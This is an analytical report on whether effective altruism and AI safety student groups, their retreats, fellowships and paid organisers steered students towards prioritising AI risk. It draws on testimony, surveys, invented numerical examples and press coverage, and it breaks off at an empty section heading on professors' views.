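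Attendees hear confident claims on subjects they know little about, and they have little time to check them because the schedule encourages them to keep meeting people. Banerjee pointed out that nobody is going to sit in their room reading arguments and counterarguments to prepare for the next day. The Harvard programme had plenty of time for walks and conversation, but no session for reading. A fellow who has just finished the course should at least know the main arguments, so this point applies most strongly to ideas the course didn't cover.

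Attendees can't check what they hear, so they have to rely on the people around them, and they start to treat widespread confidence as evidence. Banerjee thought the effect would outlast the retreat, because someone who looks into the subject at home begins with unusually high confidence in what those impressive people said and has to argue themselves out of it.

The April 2022 post and Banerjee's essay describe much the same process and differ mainly in which students they discuss. The post is about people who have already accepted an argument and need a push to act on it, while the essay is about people who haven't yet judged the argument. Banerjee quoted the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks almost everyone should learn the skill of taking ideas seriously last, after the skills for telling which ideas are correct. A single retreat can include both kinds of student, and an organizer can't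 easily tell them apart if the undecided ones nod in agreement.

*Are we cooked?* (2026), a more recent account by a Carnegie Mellon University student, supports some of this argument but not all of it. The student attended a three-day workshop run by the MIT and Harvard AI safety clubs in late March 2026, and wrote down their views during the flight there. Before the workshop, they doubted that the world would end within five years and disliked AI companies. By the end, they thought there were real reasons to expect AI to automate all research soon, and that working at OpenAI might not be inherently wrong.

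But the student also argued with other attendees on the bus back about academia and how soon powerful AI would arrive. The student still planned to go to graduate school and still believed that AI needs much stronger regulation. The setting didn't prevent dissent in this case. The lack of time to think alone was more of a problem. On the Saturday, the student spent almost every minute from 10 a.m. to 5 a.m. thinking or talking to people, and they only sat down alone to think after the bus dropped them off on the MIT campus. They felt "alone" for a couple of days afterwards, and learned that other people who go to these workshops feel the same.

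One attendee noticed that the student kept using phrases such as "ASI cant replace true knowledge" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and the student began to wonder whether this belief was just a way of coping. The observation could have been useful, but it concerns why someone holds a belief, not whether the belief is true. A less confident student might have dropped the objection because of it. This student was already interested in AI safety and described themselves as naturally stubborn, so they were probably better placed to disagree than a first-year student who had just heard of the subject.

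### When ten people agree

It can be reasonable to change your mind because many informed people disagree with you. How much you should change it depends on whether they reached their conclusions independently.

In this invented example, a newcomer arrives at a retreat thinking there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that AI safety is the world's most pressing problem. Ten people then tell the newcomer that it is. The newcomer thinks each of them was twice as likely to reach this view if it is true as if it is false, so one person's judgement should double the odds.

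If all ten worked it out independently, the newcomer should double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9, or a probability of about 99%. If all ten are repeating what they read in the same career guide, they amount to only one judgement, and the newcomer should double the odds just once, to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

| Independent judgements behind the ten opinions | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
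| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

The first row describes a retreat whose organizers invited only people who already thought AI safety was the top priority. The newcomer therefore learns nothing from how many guests agree, though any of them might still have a good argument.

The example also shows how someone can be careful after every conversation and still end up convinced, as Banerjee was, by mistakenly treating each one as new evidence. The first doubling raises the newcomer's estimate by only eight percentage points, which feels cautious.

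Banerjee suspected that few people had reached their judgements independently. Every highly engaged EA he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who had arrived already committed to animal welfare or with a strong background in biology. He doubted that many had compared causes rigorously. He thought some were relying on organizations such as 80,000 Hours, and that few would admit it, because EA expects its members to work out their own priorities.

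The people at a retreat may not be typical of the experts either. A commenter on his essay wrote that the movement's core researchers were often much less certain than the atmosphere suggested, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford were "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI. The commenter took AI risk very seriously but had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of that risk. They worried that they would have formed very different views around different people.

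A newcomer can learn more by asking people how they came to their view and what would change their mind. If ten people all name the same article, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each can describe a different route to the view.

### Time to think and somewhere to return to

The head of CEA's university groups team replied to Banerjee in a personal capacity and apologized, because he had attended one of CEA's summits. She called retreats "high-variance interventions" and thought CEA could do more to make them humble and welcoming, but she rejected the idea that they work mainly by disabling people's caution. She argued that most people never set aside time in their daily lives to consider big questions and what to do about them. A retreat, she said, gives them that time and introduces them to people who have changed their careers.

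Her own first few retreats were very intense, and she often felt that she didn't belong. She thought this was bad, though fairly common when any club takes new people away together, and she didn't regret going. Having another community to return to helped, because people there could push back on what she had heard. She strongly encouraged students to keep such communities and to have a safe way out.

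This is good advice, because friends outside EA are more likely to have reached their opinions independently. But it helps mainly after the retreat, and only if students talk to those friends before they commit. Organizers could wait until a week after students get home before asking them to apply for anything. Farestvedt's career application session does the opposite, although applying for a conversation about careers is a small commitment.

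Calling retreats "high-variance" also leaves open how often they go badly. Supporters have collected stories of changed careers, but nobody seems to have looked as hard for attendees who felt pressured.

Another commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. Its staff deliberately created the same intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ways of thinking. The commenter considered this inherently risky but had always admired how the staff used it. They taught people how to think and let them reach their own conclusions. Many of them were convinced that the world needed to reduce existential risk, but the commenter never heard them discuss how participants should apply the techniques to AI safety. After learning that EA retreats were using a similar atmosphere to steer people towards a cause, the commenter became much less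 keen on continuing the university programmes as they were.

This comparison shows that a retreat's setting can be separated from its message. An EA retreat could spend its weekend teaching students how to compare causes, as a few sessions at Harvard's did, including the forecasting workshop. But methods aren't entirely neutral, because a student who learns to multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes will find existential risk more compelling than one who learns to distrust such calculations. A fair workshop would also teach the objections to its methods.

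### A survey of conference attendees

The best attempt to measure whether an intensive EA event changes people is a study of EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference that local organizers ran in Melbourne that September with support from CEA. Two members of the organizing committee surveyed attendees just before the event and again about six months later. For comparison, they gave the same survey to people who had some contact with EA but didn't attend, most of whom they reached through EA's Australian mailing list.

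Sixty-five attendees and 69 non-attendees answered the first survey, and 38 of those attendees and 40 of those non-attendees answered the second. The 20 numerical questions covered topics such as EA friends, events, donations, volunteering and job applications. Respondents also rated how much priority the movement should give to eight causes, including AI risk.

Over six months, average donations rose by $43 (Australian) among attendees and fell by $1,263 among non-attendees, a significant difference. The researchers thought this was probably spurious, because a few large donors strongly affected the average and some people give only once a year, around the end of the Australian tax year in June. They found no significant difference on any other measure, including the priority given to AI risk. For most measures, they could rule out an effect of more than about 20%.

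Attendees started with an average of 12.9 EA friends, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had already been to nearly twice as many EA events. Comparing changes rather than levels partly corrects for these differences, but only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Attendees who were already very involved may also have had little room to become more involved.

The survey was also small. One commenter reported that it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points, equivalent to a fifth of respondents moving up one step on a scale. With about 200 people in each group, that chance would have been 80%.

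The April 2022 post claimed that retreats have a large effect on a few people. If 5% to 10% of attendees moved up two steps and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which a survey of this size would usually miss. CEA's events team similarly thinks that much of the value of conferences comes from a handful of people who find a job or a collaborator.

Conferences, like retreats, have packed days and many one-on-one conversations with committed people, but they also have hundreds of attendees, who can choose whom to meet and leave in the evening. EA Forum's *Workshops / Retreats / Summits* describes retreats as smaller, more participatory and away from daily routines, the features Banerjee thought made dissent difficult. He attended a conference and a retreat within days of each other, and the retreat was the one that changed his mind. The Australian results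 are therefore a good reason to distrust claims that EA events transform most attendees, but they are little evidence of how a retreat affects a newcomer.

### Workshops in 2025 and 2026

Organizers now often call these events workshops, and many of the events name AI in the title or the advertisement. The Global Challenges Project planned six three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley (Global Challenges Project, 2024). Students paid $35, which covered food and accommodation, and those who couldn't otherwise come could get help with travel. Attendance is usually 20 to 35, according to the project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*. The project had also advertised a free workshop in Berkeley over Thanksgiving for its applicants "interested in effective altruism". That notice also mentioned AI, but less prominently.

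The 2025 workshops were meant to help students "determine where they stand" on AI safety and biosecurity. Everyone received reading beforehand, which partly addresses Banerjee's complaint about time, provided the reading includes work by some good sceptics.

It is unclear how often students at these workshops decided that they disagreed. When Kairos took over the project, it said the data it had seen pointed to a strong record of motivating talented people to work in these fields, but it gave no figures. It also believed that the workshops' impact on each participant was "within an order of magnitude" of the impact of SPAR, its research mentoring programme, which costs about the same per person. That could mean anything from a tenth of SPAR's impact to ten times as much. Kairos expected to hold its first workshop in March or April 2026. Neither organization seems to have published follow-up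 results for past attendees.

Workshop organizers could fairly easily collect data on how attendees' views change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gave people the same survey before and after a talk at Harvard and matched the answers of 89 individuals. A workshop could do the same, and also ask attendees whether they had held back any disagreements.

Other residential events are for people who have already chosen the field. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) describes a three-day retreat in Berlin for 67 people who worked on AI safety or intended to, about half of them students. Attendees filled an empty timetable with their own sessions, so no small group decided what everyone would hear. ML4Good (2026) advertised four free, eight-day bootcamps in Europe that summer, with separate tracks for technical work and governance. These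 events are much less likely to surprise attendees with a cause they hadn't signed up for. Attendees could still feel pressure to agree on narrower questions, such as how soon dangerous AI will arrive or whether to take a job at an AI company, especially if they are the only one who disagrees during an eight-day stay.

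## Whether students' open inquiry suffered

Critics of EA fellowships claim that students came to rank AI risk above every other problem without assessing the arguments for it, and that students who disagreed lost friends, attention from organizers or access to opportunities. Either claim could be true without the other, since a stubborn student can reason well in a group that punishes dissent, and a student in a tolerant group can accept a conclusion simply because clever people hold it. Nearly all the evidence comes from EA groups, and most of it is personal testimony.

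### Three ways to reach the same answer

Suppose three students finish the same EA fellowship, and all of them now rank AI risk first.

Maya has read the critics, argued with her facilitator and decided that the case holds up, but she is wrong because one of its technical premises is false. Tom admires his facilitator and has adopted his view. That view is correct, but Tom would have been just as confident about any other cause the facilitator preferred. Ines decides that eight weeks isn't long enough for her to judge a technical question, so she looks for people who can, checks how much they disagree and whether they reached their views independently, and provisionally defers to them.

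The complaint about open inquiry applies only to Tom. Maya made an honest mistake, and Ines can explain whom she is relying on and why. But an organizer counting the fellows who prioritize AI will include all three.

Even in conversation, it is hard to tell whether students are judging arguments or deferring to the consensus. In the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, one reader argued that undergraduates new to these questions are in no position to do original work on them. The reader thought they should review other people's arguments, as the fellowship has them do, and found it unsurprising if most of them end up with the movement's most popular answer. Another reader replied that judging arguments as well as you can is different from adopting the consensus around you. Someone else pointed out that the two can look much the same and that people usually do some of each. A participant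 who had attended Arete seminars at Ivy League universities reported seeing what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation.

### What Banerjee observed

Banerjee's main evidence was that every highly engaged EA he knew had converged on AI safety, with or without a background in AI, except those who had come to EA already committed to animal welfare or who had a strong background in biology and went into biosecurity. He doubted that most of these people, including some of the exceptions, had compared causes rigorously.

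Both kinds of exception had arrived with a commitment or expertise that they could weigh against the group's view. We would expect this if the other students were accepting that view on trust. But students may also reasonably choose problems that suit them, and a biologist can probably do more about pandemics than about neural networks. That explanation works less well for the students who chose AI with no background in it.

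Banerjee's sample is a bigger problem. He described highly engaged members, who are the people left at the end of the funnel, and mainly those at one university. A student who ran the EA group at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of what he described, and suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a more accurate title. However, the Waterloo group ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody and spent its time helping students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. So its experience is compatible with Banerjee's view that the fellowship and the pressure to recruit cause the problems he described.

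The wider movement is less uniform than the people Banerjee knew. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarizes a 2024 survey of roughly 1,850 people in EA. About 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. On average, highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of EA's resources to go to long-term causes, 29.6% to helping people in the near term and 26.1% to helping animals in the near term.

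These figures don't refute Banerjee, because the respondents weren't all students, and someone who ranks AI first may still want to fund malaria nets. Engagement was also by far the strongest predictor of a person's priorities, which fits his account. Highly engaged people rated AI risks higher, while less engaged people favoured climate change and global health. But good arguments, social pressure, deference or selective dropout would each produce this pattern.

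### How a group can converge when nobody changes their mind

Banerjee's caveat about facilitators was that highly engaged members mostly had a similar worldview to begin with, which suggests that a group can converge without persuading many people. He also described how a group could come to favour AI through dropout. The people who stayed after the fellowship had accepted the later weeks' material on existential risk, longtermism and AI. Others had liked the earlier weeks on charities and animals but rejected what followed, and they might wrongly conclude that EA had no place for them. He wrote that as this happened term after term, the group became a "factory" for people who prioritized AI safety.

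An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 100 students who start a fellowship, 30 already rank AI risk first. Of those 30, 24 stay in the group, as do 16 of the other 70. Although nobody has changed their mind, the share who rank AI risk first has doubled from 30% to 60%, or 24 of the 40 who stayed.

In this example, students who rank AI first are 3.5 times as likely to stay as the others (80% compared with about 23%), so each stage multiplies the odds that a member ranks AI first by 3.5. The table shows the result if the group loses people at the same rates in an advanced fellowship and again when it chooses organizers.

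| Stage | Rank AI first | Rank something else first | Share who rank AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the fellowship | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After the fellowship | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| After the advanced fellowship | about 19 | about 4 | 84% |
| Organizers | about 15 | about 1 | 95% |

Someone who met only the organizers would report, much as Banerjee did, that almost everyone had converged on AI, even though only 30 of the 100 students ranked it first.

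It is hard to say how many students start with this view. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* reports a survey of 938 students at New York University, only 7.4% of whom could explain what EA was. After reading a short introduction to existential risk, 25.7% agreed fairly strongly that reducing it should be among the world's most important problems. Applicants to an EA fellowship are probably more sympathetic than the average student, but the introduction covered existential risk in general, and calling a problem "among the most important" is a weaker commitment than ranking AI first.

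The same students also showed some independence. The introduction mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction this century, and 51.3% of the students then put the chance at 10% or more. Yet 47.9% of that group did not consider reducing the risk a global priority. Many students apparently accepted that the risk was high, perhaps influenced by Ord's estimate, but did not draw the conclusion that EA organizers usually draw from it.

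Dropout can't be the whole explanation, though, because many people in EA do change their minds. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question prioritized a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Of those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty. When respondents had to pick one broad cause, 55% of those who chose the long-term future had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Highly engaged people were more likely to have switched than less engaged people.

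So people's views did shift, and much of the shift was in the direction Banerjee described. But the respondents were people of all ages who still felt close enough to EA to fill in its survey, and they reported their earlier views from memory. Their answers also don't show why they switched, so Maya, Tom and Ines would all have given the same one.

Even when dropout explains a group's convergence, it may have harmed open inquiry, depending on why students left. The group did nothing wrong if most of the 60 students who left in the example had exams or preferred to volunteer at a clinic. But if they left because members treated their objections as a failure to understand, the group lost the people best placed to test everyone else's reasoning.

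### What disagreement cost

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, was the commenter who told Banerjee that core researchers were less certain than the atmosphere suggested. He thought he had felt social pressure because EA's members are trying both to work out what is true and to change the world. To someone who thinks the world will end soon, he said, a person who disagrees is useless at best, and at worst harmful for spreading misinformation.

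He could see how local groups might make this worse. Their organizers want to succeed, and new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and "come to their own well-considered conclusions". The admission is significant because he has good reason to defend the movement. But the pressure he had felt was on his own beliefs. He described no particular fellowship, so his point about local groups was an inference.

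A former organizer at another university reported an experience "almost identical" to Banerjee's. They had helped restart an EA club and planned to lead it, but left because other members wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. The president and nearly all the regular members were focused on AI, and people who prioritized it seemed to get more contacts, funding, and recognition from senior people in the city's EA group. The former organizer felt sure they could get money from CEA by pretending to prioritize AI, but they weren't willing to lie and never applied, so this belief was not tested. The former organizer did have a few productive conversations about AI safety, including one with a senior person in the field.

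Some students may have hidden their disagreement. One commenter recalled a fairly new member of a university EA group who said they "should" believe that longtermism or AI safety was the top cause. When the commenter asked what they really prioritized, the member said mental health. They seemed guilty and afraid of being judged, having heard the standard answer from everyone else. This is a memory of a single conversation from a few years earlier, but it suggests that fellows may give the answer they think is expected when an organizer asks for their top cause.

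Several people disputed Banerjee's claim that nobody asks AI safety supporters for their reasons. One recalled that senior EAs had not taken them seriously because their arguments were sloppy, even though the senior EAs shared their view. Another said senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area had pressed them to explain why they worried about AI and to answer counterarguments, but thought the problem lay more with students and group leaders. In casual conversation, people ask for reasons when someone gives an unusual answer, but not when someone says they worry about AI, because that answer fits in.

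One experienced member admitted to sometimes noticing bad arguments more when the conclusion seemed wrong. If most people in a room share that habit, a student who doubts AI risk has to prepare a better case than a student who accepts it, even if nobody means to punish dissent.

There is some evidence that students in AI safety clubs continued to disagree with the clubs' views. The organizer from the University of Southern California who commented on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* in 2022 still had many members who were unconvinced of existential risk from AI. They had stayed, so disagreeing with the club's central worry can't have been very hard, though they may have had other reasons to be there. The club's course that term combined two syllabuses, and the organizer had the impression that students preferred the more practical one, especially its coding assignments.

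The Harvard and MIT clubs held a debate on whether research into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its output, does more good or harm. Afterwards, they began a document for the two sides to set out their disagreements. Because the debate was about how to make AI safer, it is better evidence that the clubs tolerated disagreement about methods than that they tolerated disagreement about whether the danger is real. Members in British Columbia also seem to have kept many of the concerns they arrived with. None of these was an EA group, and their members knew from the start that AI was the subject.

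### Trust in place of judgement

*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023) raises the same worry about AI safety groups. Participants in a reading group may skim the texts and leave with the conclusion but not the argument. Some may notice their confusion and believe the conclusion anyway. Others may keep quiet because they seem to be expected to agree with the case for AI safety. Organizers can encourage this by quoting the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe without mentioning how widely experts disagree.

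The essay lists ways things could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often they do. It also considers the opposite view, that people might do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. That seems right for someone like an accountant at a research institute, who can leave the question to colleagues. But a student who plans to do research has to choose a topic, and the essay quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah's warning that incorrect arguments lead to incorrect beliefs and then to "useless solutions".

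If students were deferring, it was probably to people inside the movement. In the 2024 survey that Ballan summarizes, people who favoured deferring to mainstream experts tended to give AI risks a lower priority. The people a fellow meets through an EA group may also have all relied on the same few sources.

Deference may last well beyond the fellowship. One commenter asked a few people with AI-related jobs in EA for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none had much of an answer. The commenter acknowledged that they might have struggled because longtermism is well supported, since it is also hard to give strong arguments against gravity. But longtermism is much less certain than gravity, and even MacAskill, who thinks AI deserves far more resources, calls longtermism "highly non-obvious".

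In interviews, CEA checked whether would-be organizers understood the EA ideas they agreed with. A lack of understanding was roughly its most common reason for turning a group down, and it told those applicants to read the main arguments and apply again. If it accepted students with gaps in their understanding, it looked for those who knew about them. The head of its university groups team acknowledged that the process let some unsuitable people through.

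This is a real safeguard, and it suggests that agreement alone was not enough to win CEA's support. But it also gives some credence to Banerjee's complaint, because people who want to run an EA group are usually among its keenest members, and CEA kept meeting applicants who had accepted the ideas before they understood them. She didn't say how many applicants CEA rejected, so the problem could have been uncommon. The interviews also didn't cover ordinary fellows, so Tom could finish the course, and even go to a retreat, before anyone asked him for the best objection to his view.

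### If the students turn out to be right

The case for worrying about AI has changed since most of these students took their fellowships. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* was drafted in December 2022. When it was published the following August, its author added that people were increasingly discussing existential risk from AI in the mainstream, and hoped that organizers would now need fewer weird arguments. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes AI progress since then as much faster than most people expected.

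This weakens Banerjee's argument that any unusual cause is a shaky choice after Arete, since AI is now a much less unusual cause. A new student can find concerned experts with no ties to the group, and someone like Ines has better reason to defer than she had in 2021.

Later evidence doesn't change how students in 2021 or 2022 formed their beliefs, because they couldn't have relied on it. Some of them may have judged the early evidence well and deserve credit for that, while others were just lucky in their choice of group.

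One commenter questioned whether it was bad for AI to dominate EA. The commenter argued that if people can do far more good by working on AI than on anything else, and there are sound public arguments for this, then treating AI like any other cause would be a big mistake. Another reader replied that Banerjee was making a different complaint. As this reader understood it, Banerjee objected that EA groups claimed to help students find their own answers, then steered them heavily towards approved ones. Groups could be doing that even if AI deserved most of the movement's money.

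The second reader is right. A student who copies the correct answer from a neighbour in an exam still can't do the next question. Students who conclude that AI matters most must then decide which research would help, whether to work for an AI company and what evidence should make them reconsider. Tom has no way to answer these questions except to ask his facilitator again.

A harder objection is that some pressure may be worth it. Another commenter thought that many people need a push to move from doing "normal things" to acting on important ideas, and are often grateful afterwards. This commenter was unsure whether groups should always put good reasoning first if that reduced their impact. But a person who had taken up the wrong cause would also be grateful, at least until they discovered the mistake. An organizer who accepts less careful reasoning for more impact also assumes that the group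 has already found the right cause, which careful reasoning is supposed to check.

MacAskill suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, so that EA could go back to asking how to do the most good. Something like this has since happened on campuses, where *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups. Students who join an AI safety club at least know which problem it is about. But one person who replied to MacAskill worried that separation would reduce the variety of views. This could apply to the clubs in particular, since a club whose members all joined because of AI has fewer people with a reason to ask whether something else matters more.

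### A study that could separate the explanations

Nobody seems to have published a survey of former fellows, including dropouts, on how they came to their views about AI. The British Columbia club's survey covered career plans, and the movement's own surveys miss most of the people who left.

A facilitator in CEA's online programme offers an informal comparison. In 2020 they decided against starting a group in Cyprus because they feared it would drift towards a single cause. They said online participants had no hierarchy or local community to impress and could easily defend their views. Some went on to work on AI safety, and others chose climate change, biorisk or founding charities. If online participants study much the same material as campus groups but converge less, social pressure is a likely reason. But one facilitator's impression of their own groups can't establish this, and people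 who choose an online course may differ from those who join a campus club.

A better study would randomly assign applicants at several EA groups to take the usual fellowship, do the same reading alone, or wait until the following term. An outside researcher would ask everyone, in confidence, which problem they ranked first, why, and what was the best objection they knew. The researcher would repeat the questions at the end of the course and a year later, and would pay dropouts to answer.

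Within the fellowship, the researcher would randomly assign students to facilitators who openly favoured different causes. At the end, the facilitators would also ask their fellows which problem they ranked first, so that the researcher could compare the public answers with the private ones. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | What the researcher should find |
|---|---|
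| Good arguments | Students who read alone move towards AI about as much as fellows do, and those who move can state strong objections |
| Social pressure | Fellows name AI more often to their facilitators than they do in private |
| Deference | Fellows' private answers follow their own facilitator's preferred cause, and many can't explain why |
| Selective dropout | The share who rank AI first rises among those who stay, but not among everyone who started |

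More than one of these could be true, and the study would give a rough idea of how much each contributes. If 30% of the waiting group and 45% of the fellows ranked AI first at the end, the researcher would need about 160 students in each arm, or nearly 500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the study would need more, because members of the same discussion group influence one another. Running it at AI safety clubs as well would show whether the results carry over, but there the researcher should ask how serious the risk is, since most applicants have already chosen the subject.

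Social pressure would be the hardest explanation to measure, because it can change what people privately believe as well as what they say. Students' answers a year later would help, because views they adopted mainly to fit in should fade once they stop seeing the group.

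## The groups' reputation on campus

Most students never join a fellowship, so they judge the group that runs it by what they hear from friends and professors and read in newspapers. Opinions of a group can differ. A professor may take its subject seriously but object to students teaching it, and a first-year student may enjoy the arguments but find the members strange. The evidence about students comes mostly from EA groups, and the evidence about faculty comes mostly from AI safety groups at Stanford and in the Netherlands. Newspapers covered both kinds of group.

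### The rumour that EA groups were cults

Before he joined Columbia's EA group, Banerjee heard a rumour that it was a cult. The rumour intrigued him, and a friend who was taking the fellowship shared what he learned each week, so Banerjee applied in the spring.

Hawking heard much the same from mathematicians at his university, usually when someone asked what they thought of EA. He also had his own reasons to avoid the local EA group, which advertised that students could easily book a walk with a committee member to talk about EA and get career advice. Every student society tried to seem warm and inviting, but he felt this one tried too hard, and it reminded him of student religious groups. Plenty of newcomers would probably welcome such a walk, but it becomes uncomfortable if they suspect the committee member already has a career in mind for them.

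One of Hawking's friends went to an EA introductory talk and liked the idea, but she didn't join because she got the impression that nobody could be only partly involved. She still finds it useful to ask herself what an effective altruist would do, and she now works in a field that 80,000 Hours recommends.

Some people who call EA a cult seem to mean that it demands total commitment, and others that it wants their money. The claim that EA tricks students into signing away their future income, which Hawking also heard, is probably a garbled version of the voluntary pledge to give 10% of one's income to charity. A cult in the strict sense also makes it hard to leave. Two former EA organizers had different experiences of leaving. Banerjee planned to keep spending time with Columbia's organizers after he resigned. The former organizer who left another university's group over its attitude to criticism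 of AI safety felt "basically fully estranged" from people whose company they had enjoyed. Neither described anyone trying to stop them from leaving.

Even people inside the movement occasionally used the word "cult". A commenter on Hawking's essay had met a would-be organizer who was pushing EA on his Mormon parents so persistently that "cult bells were ringing even in my head". The commenter worried that parents might one day lobby a university to shut down its EA group.

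### How common was this view?

We can't tell from these stories how common the opinion is, because even a rare opinion can reach nearly everyone. Suppose 2% of students call the group a cult, and each student knows 100 others, chosen at random. The chance of knowing at least one person who holds this view is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If 20% of students held it, the chance would be almost 100%. Hearing the rumour is therefore very weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. Friends also tend to share opinions, so Hawking's mathematicians may have been repeating one another.

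Counts are more useful, though the available ones are rough. At the freshers' fair in Cambridge, volunteers overheard 1% to 1.5% of visitors calling EA a cult. A new co-organizer of another EA group reported in the EA Forum thread *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* that about 200 people came to the group's stall at a clubs fair. One of them came only to complain that EA lets rich people feel good while they do bad things behind the scenes. Both figures are probably too low, since most people who dislike a group walk past its stall.

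The New York University survey found more favourable views, at least of EA's ideas. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022), in *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, found that three-quarters of the roughly 70 students who could already explain EA agreed with its ideas after reading a one-page summary, and only eight disagreed. Across the whole sample, students who didn't agree commonly complained that EA lacked empathy, was too idealistic or took a very Western view. But the researchers asked about EA's principles, and a student can accept these while finding the campus group off-putting.

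Hawking was such a student. He later got to know some older, committed members of the movement, who never tried to convert him and whose careful reasoning he admired. Their views gradually influenced his. He was fairly sure this would have happened sooner if he had never come across EA at university.

### Paying students to run a club

Banerjee called his own pay for running Columbia's EA group "outrageous". He pointed out that other students run their clubs without pay, and he was sure the campus newspaper would publish a hostile article if it learned how much he earned.

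He also doubted that the money achieved much. It hadn't made him take the role more seriously, and he didn't think other organizers worked many extra hours because of it. He wrote that most EA organizers came from wealthy backgrounds, so few of them needed the money. The estranged former organizer agreed that paying others in their club had helped only the people who were paid.

Banerjee proposed paying only organizers in financial need. Open Philanthropy was running an exit survey of the organizers it funded. If the survey showed that pay made people somewhat more committed, he suggested cutting pay to about $15 an hour, though he was "just throwing this number out there". If it showed little or no effect, he wanted to stop paying organizers. At $15 an hour, an organizer who worked ten hours a week for a thirty-week academic year would earn $4,500. The highest rate that Open Philanthropy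 paid, $80,000 for a year of full-time work, comes to about $38 an hour.

A commenter on his essay argued that students will probably emphasize AI safety if they believe funders will pay them more readily for promoting it than for promoting EA in general. Because people dislike saying things they don't believe, organizers may gradually come to hold the view they are paid to promote, without noticing the change. The effect on the movement could be large if many of its full-time staff started out as paid organizers. The commenter accepted that some pay might be necessary but preferred to err on the side of too little.

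This account is plausible, but nobody in the exchange had evidence that it had happened. It also weakens the case for need-based pay, because a student who relies on the money for rent has more reason to keep a funder happy than one who spends it on holidays. A fixed wage that doesn't depend on the organizer's views or recruitment numbers would reduce this pressure.

The head of CEA's university groups team replied that Open Philanthropy paid for most organizers' time, but that CEA also offered some stipends. She was sympathetic to need-based pay but said need was hard to track. CEA had instead made its stipends opt-in. It also held back part of each stipend until the end of the semester, when it could check that the organizer had met its requirements. She thought organizers shouldn't expect payment for this kind of work. CEA was considering dropping stipends while it collected data on whether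 they helped.

Her experience supports part of Banerjee's proposal. She had worked several part-time jobs at university, and a stipend let her spend those hours on her EA group instead. In her last semester she no longer needed the money and turned it down. An opt-in system works well if everyone behaves as she did, but a wealthy student can still opt in. Holding back part of the money is sensible if organizers only have to show that they ran the sessions, but requiring a certain number of members would strengthen the incentive that worried Hawking.

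Pay is now a smaller issue at AI safety clubs because Kairos apparently considers stipends only for graduate students. Undergraduates who run a club on these terms are volunteers, like the officers of most other student societies.

### Two newspaper reports, four months apart

Banerjee's fear of bad publicity was reasonable, because The Washington Post had described organizers' pay a month before he published his essay. The article, which the Anchorage Daily News republished in July 2023, described wealthy technology donors recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight rogue AI, and put Open Philanthropy's spending on a talent pipeline at nearly half a billion dollars. Critics told the reporter that the movement was unscientific and that its claims could sound more like religion than research. When the reporter told Mukobi, the Stanford organizer, that some people considered the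 movement cultish, he said he understood the concerns.

A member of Open Philanthropy's staff responded online that the half-billion figure was accurate as a total for eight years of work on AI, provided it included spending on EA and existential risk that was only partly about AI. According to the staff member, less than 5% had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. The $80,000 was prorated, so only a student who took a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city might receive that much, and most grants were far smaller. Nearly all groups had budgets well below the $100,000 maximum given in the article. One American organizer's typical budget was about $7,500, including $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

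The response mostly corrected the impression the figures gave. The reporter had written that leaders could receive "as much as" $80,000 and had listed think tanks, prizes and research grants among the things the half-billion dollars paid for, but a hurried reader could still have concluded that most of the money went to students. Still, 5% of half a billion dollars is $25 million, and even a fraction of that would be a remarkable sum for student societies.

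In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson published a much friendlier report on the Harvard AI Safety Team. The club had grown to 35 students from Harvard and MIT, and about 50 others were taking its fellowship. Members described their research, such as new ways to detect unusual behaviour by AI systems and a project to find which parts of a system are responsible for particular behaviours. The club's founder said he had started it after coming across the arguments about AI risk during his own machine-learning research. The article didn't mention EA, the club's funding or any critics.

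The two reports gave nearly opposite impressions of the same sort of club. The Crimson's short profile relied on members describing their work, while the Post's reporter traced the donors and interviewed outsiders. Neither newspaper checked what other students thought. A Harvard student who read only the Crimson would have learned what the club studied but not who funded it, which is one reason a later exposé can come as a surprise.

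### What professors thought

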